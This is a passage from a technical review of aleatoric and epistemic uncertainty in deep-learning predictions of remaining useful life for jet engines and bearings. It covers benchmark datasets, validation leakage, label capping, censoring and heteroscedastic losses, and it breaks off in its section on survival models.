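# Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep-Learning Predictions of Remaining Useful Life for Maintenance

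## Remaining useful life and the two kinds of uncertainty in predicting it

Remaining useful life (RUL) is the time or number of operating cycles a machine part has left before it fails or crosses a failure limit. Engineers call the task of predicting it prognostics. A good prediction lets an operator replace a part shortly before it would break, which usually costs less than waiting for the breakdown or replacing every part on a fixed schedule. Della Libera (2019) reported in *A Comparative Study between Bayesian and Frequentist Neural Networks* that neural networks trained on sensor data have outperformed older prediction methods on the standard benchmarks. But most of these networks output a single number, which is almost never exactly right.

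A neural network's prediction of remaining useful life can be wrong for two reasons. Parts of the same design doing the same work fail at different times, which causes aleatoric uncertainty. The network may also have been trained on too few failures, or on none like the one now developing, which causes epistemic uncertainty. More training data of the same kind reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

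### From sensor readings to a predicted lifetime

Engine A, a hypothetical example, is a turbofan, the type of jet engine that hangs under an airliner's wing. Its sensors measure temperatures and pressures along the air path, shaft speeds and fuel flow. Condition monitoring means recording such signals and checking them for signs of wear. None of the sensors measures wear directly, but a worn compressor causes small shifts in several readings at once. These shifts are easy to confuse with the effects of altitude or thrust.

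To learn how the shifts relate to remaining life, a network needs examples in which the remaining life is known. These come from run-to-failure records, which contain a unit's sensor history from first use to failure. If an engine failed after its 200th flight, its data at flight 150 can be given an RUL label of 50 flights. An engine that mechanics overhauled at flight 150 has no such label, because nobody knows when it would have failed.

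Della Libera prepared the data in a typical way. He rescaled each sensor's readings to the range −1 to 1 and, for engines flown under a single operating condition, dropped seven of the 21 sensors because their readings never changed. He then slid a window of 30 flights along each record, one flight at a time. Each window is a table of 30 flights by 14 sensors, and its label is the RUL at the last flight in it. A record of *L* flights yields *L* − 30 + 1 windows, so the engine that failed at flight 200 supplies 171 training examples. For engine A, still in service, the network uses the latest 30 flights to estimate how many remain.

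A young engine shows no wear yet, so its readings reveal little about whether it has 180 flights left or 250. Della Libera therefore followed the common practice of capping training labels at 125 flights. Some researchers also cap the test labels, which makes their errors look smaller than those of researchers who don't. His most accurate model on one subset had a root-mean-square error (a typical error size that gives extra weight to large misses) of 14.5 flights against the true lifetimes and 13.1 against the capped ones.

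A model can express the uncertainty in its RUL prediction as a predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible RUL values. People usually report this distribution as an interval. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bearing with 120 ± 15 weeks left, where the range is meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. The interval alone does not show how much of those 15 weeks comes from random variation and how much from limited knowledge.

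### The simulated engines behind most studies

Real run-to-failure records are scarce. Machines that do run to failure often had no monitoring equipment on them, and operators do not let closely monitored machines fail. Saxena (2010), in *Simulating Degradation Data for Prognostic Algorithm Development*, called this a paradox. Manufacturers and airlines have also been unwilling to publish the records they have, partly for fear of legal consequences. So the two turbofan data sets used in most of the studies discussed here are simulated.

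The older one, C-MAPSS, is named after the NASA engine simulator that generated it and dates from a 2008 prediction contest. *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, by Saxena, Goebel and colleagues, describes how the data were generated. Each engine starts with a random amount of wear, then loses flow and efficiency exponentially, at a random rate. A health index tracks the smallest of several safety margins, and the engine has failed when the index reaches zero. NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* divides the engines into four subsets. FD001 and FD003 each have 100 training engines flown under one condition, at sea level, while FD002 has 260 and FD004 about 250, flown under six conditions. In FD001 and FD002 the only fault is wear in the high-pressure compressor, and the other two subsets add a fan fault. Each row of data covers one flight and contains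 three operating settings and 21 sensor readings. The training records run to failure, while the test records stop some time before it, and the task is to predict the remaining life.

*Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions for Prognostics and Diagnostics* (Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) introduced N-CMAPSS, a successor to C-MAPSS designed to resemble real engines more closely. The data were made by feeding recordings from a commercial jet into the same NASA simulator, so they cover climb, cruise and descent instead of one snapshot in cruise. They include 128 engines and seven failure modes, with 14 measured signals and four descriptors of flight conditions sampled once a second. In C-MAPSS, when a fault begins is unrelated to how the engine was flown, so a model can predict only how the fault grows, whereas in N-CMAPSS it depends on how the engine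 was flown, because a fault begins once a component has absorbed more energy than it can withstand.

N-CMAPSS combines real flights with simulated damage. Arias Chao and colleagues sped up the ageing, so their engines last on the order of 100 flights, while real ones last thousands. They also had no field data for setting the level of sensor noise. N-CMAPSS is a harder test than C-MAPSS, but good results on either do not show how well a method would work on an airline's own fleet. Bearing studies mostly use physical test rigs, where engineers run a bearing under load until it fails. These failures are real, but the machine is far simpler than an engine.

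### Aleatoric uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from random variation and noise, and more training data of the same kind would not remove it. Engine A has at least three sources of it.

Sensor noise is the simplest. Two readings of the same temperature differ slightly, which blurs any estimate of how worn the engine is.

Manufacturing variation means that no two engines leave the factory identical. The N-CMAPSS simulator represents this by giving each component a random initial wear and a random limit on the energy it can absorb. After a fault begins, the loss in a component follows exp(*a t*<sup>*b*</sup>) − 1, where *t* counts flights and each engine has its own *a*, between 0.001 and 0.003, and its own *b*, between 1.4 and 1.6. If *t* starts at the onset of the fault, a 5% loss takes about 6 flights with the fastest pair of values and about 16 with the slowest, before any further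 noise. Two engines with the same wear can therefore have quite different remaining lives.

Future load is the third source of uncertainty. Arias Chao and colleagues compared three N-CMAPSS engines, one each on long, medium and short routes, and the fault began after 19, 24 and 36 flights respectively. The airline may move engine A from short hops to ocean crossings next month, and the engine's sensor data so far would not show that.

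Noise is homoscedastic if it is constant for all inputs and heteroscedastic if it varies with the input. The standard illustration of heteroscedastic noise comes from *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017). A network that estimates distances from a photograph should give a confident estimate when the picture has strong texture and perspective lines, but not when it shows a blank wall. Similarly, early in the life of engine A, nearly all of the random events that will decide when it fails are still ahead, so its possible failure dates are far apart. They are closer together near the end, when a fault is well developed. A model with constant noise would predict the same spread at both times, which would be too narrow early on and too wide near the end, when a maintenance decision is needed soon.

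### Epistemic uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more or better data would reduce it. The obvious cause in prognostics is that there are few failures to learn from, and a large dataset can hide this. In *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics*, Basora, Viens and colleagues (2023) trained their networks on 238,182 sensor windows from N-CMAPSS, but all of these came from 33 engines. A network can learn a lot about one engine's wear from thousands of windows, but they give it only one example of how long such an engine lasts.

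Unseen failure modes are the more dangerous cause. If engine A's fan begins to fail, a network trained only on FD001, which has no examples of fan failure, will still predict a lifetime based on patterns of compressor wear. Engineers call such a unit out-of-distribution because its operation or degradation differs from everything in the training data. This can happen without an unusual fault: Basora and colleagues identified four of their 21 test engines whose wear went beyond the range of the training engines, even though the same simulator had produced both groups.

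Nemani and colleagues list further causes of epistemic uncertainty, including a badly chosen network architecture, a missing input and training that settles on a poor solution. Their remedies include adding records, choosing better inputs and building physical laws into the training. They warn that if the new records are noisier than the old ones, epistemic uncertainty falls in the region the new records cover but aleatoric uncertainty rises there, so the total may barely change.

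In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty are mixed, and the boundary between them depends on the engineer's choice of sensors and model. Slides from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, illustrate this with the example of a cracking weld.

### Where the two terms come from

Fox and Ulkumen (2011) trace the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to the beginnings of probability theory in the seventeenth century, when Pascal worked both on games of chance, whose outcomes vary from one round to the next, and on a wager over whether God exists, which is already either true or false. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) derives "aleatory", the older English form of aleatoric, from the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. It credits the distinction to work on risk from 1990.

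Engineers now most often cite Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on the safety of structures. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees no such possibility. The label therefore depends on what someone could do next, which suits maintenance well. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, still build on that paper and add that the two kinds interact. In their example, the wind load on a building is random, but engineers know its statistics only from a limited run of past measurements, so the estimate of the randomness is itself uncertain.

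Kendall and Gal brought the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty into mainstream deep learning in 2017. They worked with images, where data are abundant, and concluded that aleatoric uncertainty was usually more useful to model because large data sets had already removed most of the epistemic uncertainty. They also found that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot reveal an input unlike the training data. Two years later, Della Libera reached the opposite conclusion for machines. He argued that labelled failures are scarce, so he modelled epistemic uncertainty and set aleatoric uncertainty to zero. Labelled failures are scarce for most fleets, but that does not justify leaving out aleatoric uncertainty. Even when many failures have been recorded, an engine can still have a wide range of possible failure dates, and a model that omits this scatter will report far too narrow a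 range.

### Why a maintenance planner needs to tell them apart

Suppose the forecast for engine A is wide because engines in its condition can fail at any point over a long stretch of flights, and the records already include many such engines. Waiting for more records of the same kind would not narrow the forecast. The planner can instead set a safety margin by removing the engine early enough that only a small, chosen fraction of such engines would have failed by then, though this loses some useful life.

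Suppose instead that the forecast is equally wide because hardly any records resemble engine A's. The planner still needs a margin, probably a larger one, because the width is itself a rough estimate. Unlike in the previous case, more information can help. The planner can order an inspection, ask another operator for records of the same fault, or refer the case to an engineer. The National Academies also recommend gathering information when uncertainty is epistemic, provided that there is time and the information is not too expensive. They add that new information sometimes widens the uncertainty by exposing a problem that nobody had considered. The planner would still benefit from knowing about such a problem in engine A.

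The effects of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty differ more as the fleet grows. Random scatter partly evens out over fifty engines, because some fail earlier than predicted and others later. But Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen stressed that epistemic uncertainty can make separate random events depend on one another. If the training data lack a fault that is spreading through the fleet, predictions for all the affected engines will probably be wrong in the same direction at about the same time, and a stock of spares sized for independent failures can run out.

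## Why neural networks are overconfident about lifetimes

A planner can choose a sensible safety margin for engine A only if the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate, and those of neural networks tend to be too low. A model is overconfident if its intervals contain the true value less often than they should, such as when its 90% intervals contain the true RUL only 70% of the time. Some causes lie in how engineers train the networks, and others in the available failure records. Common tests don't reveal the overconfidence.

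### One number and no spread

Most RUL networks learn by minimising squared error. Training adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to make the average squared difference between predictions and labels as small as possible. Suppose half of the past engines with readings like engine A's failed after 30 more flights and half after 70. The single prediction that minimises squared error is 50, so the network learns to output 50, although none of these engines failed then. It would also output 50 if half had failed after 49 flights and half after 51, so its output doesn't distinguish the two cases.

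In *A probabilistic Bayesian recurrent neural network for remaining useful life prognostics*, Caceres, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) warned that single estimates of remaining useful life are usually overconfident and could have severe consequences in safety-critical industries. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction of Remaining Useful Life in Complex Systems*, Xu and Zio (2024) found that most data-driven methods still gave only a single estimate. Engineers can add a second output that predicts the variance, but training can make that variance too small.

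The missing spread matters even more because overestimating an engine's life has worse consequences than underestimating it. If the network underestimates engine A's life by ten flights, the airline replaces the engine early and loses ten flights of use. If it overestimates by ten, the engine may fail in service, leading to a safety risk, an unplanned removal, cancelled flights and perhaps damage to other parts.

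The score that Saxena and colleagues devised for C-MAPSS reflects this difference. Cheng and Miao (2026), in *CruiseBench*, a benchmark built from the cruise phase of N-CMAPSS flights, still use it. If *d* is the predicted RUL minus the true RUL, each prediction adds a penalty of

- exp(*d*/10) − 1 for an overestimate, and
- exp(−*d*/13) − 1 for an underestimate.

An overestimate of 10 flights adds 1.7 to the penalty, and an underestimate of 10 adds 1.2. At 50 flights, the penalties are 147 and 46. The prediction with the lowest expected penalty is therefore below the mean, by an amount that depends on the spread. If engine A's possible lifetimes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 flights, the best prediction is about 2 flights below the mean. With a standard deviation of 20, it is about 6 below. A network that outputs only the mean doesn't provide the spread needed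 for this correction. With real costs, the correction can be much larger. Mitici, de Pater and colleagues (2023) found in *Dynamic predictive maintenance for multiple components using data-driven probabilistic RUL prognostics* that the best time to replace a simulated engine was close to the lower end of its 99% interval.

Because the score's penalty grows exponentially with the error, a few bad predictions can dominate the total. Cheng and Miao trained one type of network five times on the same N-CMAPSS subset. The root-mean-square error barely changed between runs, at 9.28 ± 0.42 flights, but the score varied widely, at 30.5 ± 37.7 in units of 10,000.

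### Many windows, few engines

The 238,182 training windows in the benchmark by Basora and colleagues came from 33 engines, or about 7,200 windows per engine. A short calculation shows why the smaller number is the one that counts. Suppose that lifetimes differ between engines with a standard deviation of 20 flights, and an engineer wants to know the average lifetime. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimated average and the true one, equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent observations:

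- 33 engines give 20/√33 ≈ 3.5 flights.
- 238,182 windows, treated as independent, give 20/√238,182 ≈ 0.04 flights.

The second figure is 85 times too small because all 7,200 windows from one engine share the same lifetime. If each of *n* engines supplies *m* windows and the correlation between windows from the same engine is *ρ*, the variance of the average is (*σ*²/*nm*)(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *σ* is the standard deviation. When *ρ* is 1, as it is for lifetimes, this reduces to *σ*²/*n*, which does not depend on *m*. Extra windows do help a network average out sensor noise, which has a low correlation from one window to the next, but they don't help it learn how engines differ.

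Ordinary training and most Bayesian neural networks treat every window as a separate example. The weights of a Bayesian network are probability distributions that narrow as data accumulate, so they narrow as if the data came from hundreds of thousands of engines.

An error of 3.5 flights is small beside a scatter of 20, but it applies to a single average, and a network has to learn much more than that. The 33 engines belong to five subsets with different combinations of faults, which leaves fewer than seven per subset on average. Seven engines determine their subset's average only to within about 8 flights. Different routes divide the engines further.

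Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction*, turned the same idea into a theorem. They reduce each engine's history to one number, the network's squared error averaged over that engine's life. Readings within an engine can be strongly correlated without affecting the argument, since only the one number enters the statistics and separate engines are independent. With probability 1 − *δ*, the gap between the average error on the training engines and the average error on the whole fleet is then at most

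*B*² √[(2*p* ln(2*en*/*p*) + 2 ln(4/*δ*)) / *n*],

where *n* is the number of engines, *B* is the largest RUL the network can predict, *p* measures how flexible the network is and *e* is Euler's number. The number of windows does not appear. Halving the permitted gap takes roughly four times as many engines.

The formula is too loose to use as it stands. For 100 engines and a small recurrent network, it gives a limit above *B*², the largest squared error possible. Using a constant calibrated on data, Le and Nguyen estimated that such a network needs about 200 engines to reach a typical error of 20 flights on FD001, but published networks reach 12 to 14 flights with 100 engines. Their theorem is therefore more useful for deciding what to count than for estimating how many engines are enough.

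### Validating on familiar engines

Engineers set aside part of the data as a validation set, which they use to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. Basora and colleagues chose 10% of their windows at random for validation, so these came from the same 33 engines as the training windows. A network that has memorised that a certain pattern of readings belongs to an engine with 40 flights left will do well on a neighbouring window from that engine, even if it has learned nothing about wear. The final test used 21 other engines, but the validation set had already shaped the models.

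Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, measured the effect on a recording from a bearing test rig. Their network classified how far the bearing was through its life. When they split overlapping windows at random, it was right 99.9% of the time. When they cut the recording into blocks of time and kept each block whole, the same design was right about 30% of the time, roughly what guessing would achieve. This is an extreme case, because they used one small recording and predicted classes instead of lifetimes. The 30% figure also varied between 20% and 60% across training runs.

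The best evidence for RUL itself comes from Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. They used conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from a model's errors on data held back from training. When they held back whole C-MAPSS engines, the simplest version's 95% intervals contained the true RUL of new engines 96% of the time. When they held back random flights, leaving other flights by the same engines in the training data, coverage fell to 90%, and to 78% in the worst range of RUL. The intervals also became about a quarter narrower, so an engineer who saw only the two sets of intervals would probably prefer the less reliable set.

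The remedy is to split the data by engine. Each engine goes into the training, validation or test set before its record is cut into windows, and the sensor scaling uses only the training engines. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, a 2025 study of bearing diagnosis, likewise recommends keeping all measurements from one bearing in the same set. With 33 engines, a 10% validation set holds only three, which is too few to represent a fleet, so it is better to train several times and leave out different engines each time.

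Recent work does not always do this. *When Linear RUL Labels Disagree with Vibration Degradation* (2026) reserves whole bearings for the final test but still draws its validation windows at random, which it calls optimistic. Splitting by engine may not keep the test independent either. Cheng and Miao report the lowest test error reached in each training run, so the test engines help select the model. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) uses the first fifth of each engine's life as a baseline, whose length is unknown until the engine fails.

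### Capped training labels

Della Libera caps the training labels at 125 flights. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026) reports that most deep-learning papers on C-MAPSS have used the same cap since 2018. The cap helps because training no longer pushes the network to tell apart healthy engines that look the same, and can focus on the last part of life, when maintenance decisions are made.

Capping the labels at 125 flights removes uncertainty from them early in an engine's life, when it is greatest. FD001's 100 training engines made 20,631 flights, an average of 206, so a typical engine has the label 125 for its first 81 flights. An engine with 180 flights left and one with 250 left get the same label, and the network can match it with almost no error. If the network also outputs a variance, it learns a variance close to zero for young engines. Its output then looks like a confident forecast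 of 125 flights, although it means only that the engine has at least 125 left.

A lower cap also makes a model look more accurate. Cheng and Miao tried three caps on each N-CMAPSS subset. On the subset with fan faults, lowering the cap from 52 flights to 38 cut the error of their best network from 6.9 flights to 4.3, with the same engines and network design. They advise against comparing results that use different caps. Basora and colleagues set a separate cap for each engine, equal to its RUL when the fault began, which the simulator records but an airline does not.

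A planner may not care whether engine A has 180 or 250 flights left, since neither calls for action now, but someone ordering spare engines long in advance might. The system can display any output near the cap as "more than 125 flights", and its developers can report errors against the true lifetimes. Della Libera reported errors against both the true and the capped lifetimes.

### Engines replaced before they fail

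A capped label is a lower limit that the network treats as an exact value. Many lifetimes in maintenance records are also known only as lower limits. If an airline replaces an engine after 190 flights, the record shows that the engine would have lasted more than 190, but not how many more. Statisticians call this right censoring, and *SurvCF(t)* (2026) describes it as the dominant case in predictive maintenance, because modern machines are reliable and observation periods are short. Deliberate testing is a poor substitute for complete maintenance records. Le and Nguyen say accelerated life tests for turbofans cost millions of dollars, and the bearing data set they examined has only six training records.

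An engineer who needs exact labels may drop the engines that did not fail. Suppose lifetimes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 200 flights and a standard deviation of 20, and the airline replaces every surviving engine at 190. About 31% of engines fail before then, with a mean life of 177 flights and a standard deviation of only 10. A network trained on these failures will predict failure too early, which is cheaper than predicting it too late, but it will also predict only half the true spread.

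Survival analysis, a branch of statistics that began in medicine and reliability engineering, can use the incomplete records. Instead of minimising squared error, the engineer chooses the model that maximises

Σ ln *f*(*t*) + Σ ln *S*(*c*).

The first sum runs over engines that failed, and *f*(*t*) is the probability density the model gives to the observed failure time *t*. The second runs over engines that left service at time *c*, and *S*(*c*) is the probability of surviving beyond *c*. An engine replaced at 190 flights then counts as evidence that its lifetime is above 190 flights. This works only if replacement is unrelated to the engine's condition once the factors already in the model are taken into account. If mechanics remove the engines that look worst, the engines removed early were about to fail, and a model that treats them as ordinary survivors will overestimate life.

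Incomplete records are also less informative than complete ones, especially if damage speeds up towards the end. Le and Nguyen calculated the loss for units that all leave service at the same fraction of their lives. If damage grows with the cube of elapsed time, as they assume for bearings, a record that stops halfway contains 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or 3%, of the information about the state of wear, so it takes 32 such records to match one complete record. For the failure date, the fraction is 0.5<sup>7</sup>, so it takes 128 records. If damage is fast at first and then levels off, records covering 60% of life keep 96% of the information about wear. The training engines in C-MAPSS and N-CMAPSS all run to failure, so networks trained on them get more complete records than most operators could supply.

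### New faults and operating conditions

Splitting the data by engine shows how well a network will do on another engine from the same fleet, flown in the same way, but not how it will do when airlines change routes, carry heavier loads or meet faults that no training engine had. *Beyond Group Splits* (2026) compared similar splits for a model that estimated the remaining shelf life of fruit from images. The typical error was 2.4 days when images of the same fruit could appear in both the training and test data, 3.1 days for fruit the model had not seen, and 4.7 days for fruit kept under unfamiliar storage conditions.

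Varied operating conditions make engines harder to predict even when the training data include them. Mitici and colleagues' predictions had errors of 12.4 and 12.2 flights on the two C-MAPSS subsets with one operating condition, and 13.7 and 16.0 flights on the two with six.

Lawal and colleagues trained 12 methods on FD001, where only the compressor wears, and tested them on FD003, which has the same flight conditions but adds fan faults. The typical method's error grew 1.4-fold. The share of true RULs inside the 95% intervals ranged from 53% to 99%, depending on the method. The simplest conformal method still covered 94%, but its intervals were roughly 80 flights wide on a scale capped at 125. FD003 also contains compressor wear, which the models had seen, so a fleet with only new faults would be a harder test.

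One of the 12 methods compares new sensor readings with the training data and gives no interval if they differ too much. It gave no interval for 37% of the FD003 flights, and its intervals contained the true remaining life for 97% of the rest. But readings from the two subsets overlap widely, and Lawal and colleagues point out that no check on readings alone can detect a fault that changes the remaining life associated with familiar readings.

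A change of operating range can degrade predictions more than a new fault. In the same study, methods trained to estimate compressor wear in a ship's gas turbine at speeds up to 21 knots were tested at 24 to 27 knots, and the typical error grew 14-fold. One method was a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. With default settings, its intervals contained every true value but were twice as wide as the entire range of possible values. With the settings that did best at the slower speeds, they contained 80% of the true values.

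Across all seven engineering data sets in the study, intervals from three neural methods designed to express epistemic uncertainty (a Bayesian network, Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble) covered about 96% of true values on familiar data. After the most severe shift they covered 54%, 65% and 60%, because the intervals did not widen as fast as the errors grew. The ensemble still gave wider intervals to its worse predictions, so the widths remained useful for ranking predictions by reliability, even though they were too narrow. Basora and colleagues found a worse failure on N-CMAPSS, where the predicted uncertainty was slightly lower for engines with unfamiliar wear.

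Lawal and colleagues found that tuned settings that improved a method's intervals on held-back data from the familiar range were no more likely than the defaults to do so after a severe shift. They used small networks, with at most 3,000 training rows each, and did not test the larger sequence models now common in RUL work. Larger models might have smaller errors, but validation engines from the old routes would still give no information about the new ones. An airline that moves engine A from short hops to ocean crossings needs some measurements from engines already flying the long routes before it can rely on the network's intervals there.

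## Predicting the random scatter in failure times

A network trained with squared error outputs a single number, which doesn't show how widely the failure dates of similar engines vary. The most common way to add this spread is to use a heteroscedastic network, which outputs a mean and a variance for each window of sensor readings. These define a normal (Gaussian) distribution of possible RUL values. Because the variance depends on the input, it can be large early in engine A's life and small near the end. Nix and Weigend proposed this design for small networks in 1994.

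### The Gaussian loss

Maintenance records show when an engine failed, but not how much the failure dates of similar engines vary, so the variance output has no label to copy. Training instead looks for the outputs that make the recorded lifetimes most probable. This amounts to minimising the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which for one window is

½ ln *σ*² + (*y* − *μ*)² / (2*σ*²) + ½ ln 2π,

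where *y* is the true RUL, *μ* is the predicted mean and *σ*² is the predicted variance. The last term is a constant, so it has no effect on training and the figures below leave it out.

Suppose the network predicts 50 flights for engine A and the engine lasts 60, a miss of 10. The loss then depends on the predicted standard deviation *σ*:

- *σ* = 5 gives 1.6 + 2.0 = 3.6.
- *σ* = 10 gives 2.3 + 0.5 = 2.8.
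- *σ* = 20 gives 3.0 + 0.1 = 3.1.

A small *σ* increases the penalty for an error, while a large *σ* increases the first term, and the loss is lowest when *σ* equals the size of the error. If many engines share the same readings, the best *σ*² is their average squared error. In an earlier example, half of the engines failed after 30 flights and half after 70. A heteroscedastic network would learn a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20 for them. If half had failed after 49 flights and half after 51, the mean would still be 50 but the standard deviation would be 1.

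### Variance collapse

This works only if the errors in training are as large as the errors on new engines. A large network can memorise its training engines, especially when each one supplies thousands of windows. Its training error then approaches zero, and the best *σ* shrinks with it. With *σ* equal to the error, the loss is 0.5 for an error of 1 flight, −1.8 for 0.1 and −4.1 for 0.01, with no lower limit. When the error reaches zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the variance is 1/(2*σ*²). This is always positive and grows as the variance shrinks, so training lowers the variance at an increasing rate. If such a network predicts a new engine's life with *σ* = 1 and misses by 10 flights, the failure lies ten standard deviations from the mean, which is practically impossible under a normal distribution.

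Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, showed that the loss has no minimum if a network can reproduce even one label exactly. They trained many networks with different penalties on the weights that produce the mean and the variance. With weak penalties, the networks memorised the data and the predicted variance vanished. With a stronger penalty on the mean alone, the networks predicted nearly the same mean for every input and treated all the differences between labels as noise. Good fits lay between these extremes, with penalties on both outputs, and the change from one behaviour to the other could be abrupt. Wong-Toi and colleagues reduced the search for suitable penalties from two settings to one, but an engineer still has to search for that one.

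Another remedy is to learn the variance from data that the network has not memorised. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, trained a network to predict the mean, froze it, and then fitted a simple variance model to its internal layers using held-back data. This usually matched or beat training the mean and variance together on molecules, face photographs and two tabular datasets. They also found that jointly trained networks often ranked their predictions correctly from less to more uncertain even after the variances had shrunk almost to zero. Multiplying all the variances by one constant, fitted on held-back data, restored their scale.

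In one of their molecular tests, 200 held-back examples, about 0.2% of the training data, were enough. The same number of engine windows may be less informative, because they can all come from a single engine. Srinivasan, Andresen and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Survival-Based Aging Models with Data-Driven RUL Prognostics*, fitted the spread for an N-CMAPSS network on two validation engines. On three subsets, the network's 95% intervals contained 80%, 89% and 85% of the true values. Two engines are a small sample, but the method probably caused part of the shortfall. Srinivasan and colleagues trained a second network to predict the size of the error and used its output as the standard deviation. For normally distributed errors, the average size of the error is only 0.8 standard deviations, so 95% intervals built this way would contain about 88% of true values even if the second network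 were perfect.

### Neglected hard cases and the beta-weighted loss

The Gaussian loss can also make the predicted mean worse. With squared error, an example's influence on the mean is proportional to its error. With the Gaussian loss, the gradient for the mean is (*μ* − *y*)/*σ*², so a window with a large predicted variance has little influence. For example, an easy window with an error of 1 flight and a *σ* of 1 has a gradient of 1, while a hard window with an error of 10 flights and a *σ* of 10 has a gradient of only 0.1. The hard window therefore has less influence on the mean, even though its error is ten times larger.

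Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed how this reinforces itself. If the network fits some inputs badly early in training, it learns a large variance for them, which reduces their influence and keeps the fit bad. They trained networks on a simple sine curve with very little noise. Networks trained with squared error reached the best possible fit after about 100,000 updates, but those trained with the Gaussian loss still hadn't fitted part of the curve after 10 million. In another test, networks predicted how an object would slide in response to an action. The Gaussian loss produced very accurate predictions for the easy examples and large variances for a group of hard ones, which were the most important to get right.

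The same problem could arise with a rare engine fault. The network might output a large variance for the few engines that had it instead of learning how the fault develops, and a planner would then mistake a learnable pattern for random scatter.

Seitzer and colleagues repaired the loss by multiplying each example's term by *σ*<sup>2*β*</sup>, where *β* is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. The software treats this factor as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, so the network can't lower its loss by changing the factor itself. The gradient for the mean becomes (*μ* − *y*)/*σ*<sup>2−2*β*</sup>, with the following sizes for the two windows:

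| *β* | Easy window (error 1, *σ* 1) | Hard window (error 10, *σ* 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original loss) | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (same as squared error) | 1 | 10 |

They recommend starting with *β* = 0.5. In the sliding test, this cut the typical error to a third of that under the original loss. It was among the most accurate methods on seven of 12 small data sets, compared with five for the original loss and all 12 for plain squared error.

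Later results make the repair look less urgent. Jordahn and colleagues compared several versions of the loss and saw little of the accuracy problem when they trained until the mean stopped improving. They suspect that earlier researchers stopped too soon because they monitored the likelihood instead. The beta-weighted loss still gave slightly better means on most of their tasks, and it takes only a few lines of code. But it doesn't prevent variance collapse. For a memorised window, the gradient for the variance is 1/(2*σ*<sup>2−2*β*</sup>), which is positive, so training keeps shrinking the variance and the engineer needs held-back engines with either loss.

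### Skewed lifetimes and several possible faults

A normal distribution is symmetric and has no lower limit, but a remaining life can't be negative. If the network predicts 10 flights with a standard deviation of 8, it gives an 11% probability to a negative remaining life. Srinivasan and colleagues cut off the negative part and rescale the rest, which is adequate if the true distribution is roughly symmetric.

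Reliability engineers more often use the Weibull distribution, which allows only positive lifetimes and can be skewed. The probability of surviving beyond age *t* is

*S*(*t*) = exp[−(*t*/*λ*)<sup>*k*</sup>],

where *λ* sets the scale and *k* the shape. The hazard, which is the failure rate among units that have survived so far, rises with age if *k* is above 1 and stays constant if *k* equals 1. With *λ* = 200 flights and *k* = 5, 79% of new engines reach 150 flights and 55% reach 180. An engine that has already reached 150 therefore has a 30% chance of failing within the next 30 flights (1 − 0.55/0.79).

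A neural network can output *λ* and *k* instead of a mean and a variance, so that the curve depends on the sensor readings. Rives and Lopez (2025), in *WTNN*, designed such a network for a fleet of military vehicles that work in very varied conditions. It lets engineers build in what they already know about which factors matter most, which is useful when failures are scarce. Von Hahn and Mechefske (2022), in *Knowledge Informed Machine Learning using a Weibull-based Loss Function*, added a Weibull assumption to the training loss of a bearing network. This improved predictions on one public data set but was less effective on another.

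Neither distribution suits an engine that may have one of two faults. For the engines that failed after 30 or 70 flights, a normal distribution with a mean of 50 is highest where no engine failed. A mixture distribution, which is a weighted sum of several curves, can have a peak at both 30 and 70. *Deep Learning-Based Residual Useful Lifetime Prediction for Assets with Uncertain Failure Modes* (2024) tests mixtures of Weibull, log-normal and log-logistic curves on 100 turbofan engines. A mixture has more parameters to learn, so it is worth using only if the records include a reasonable number of failures of each kind.

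### Learning from engines that did not fail

Survival analysis can use the records of engines replaced early, which squared error and the ordinary Gaussian loss can't. It works with any distribution that has a survival function *S*(*t*), including the Weibull and the normal. *SurvCF(t)* cites DeepSurv and DeepHit as neural survival models that can learn directly from sensor sequences.

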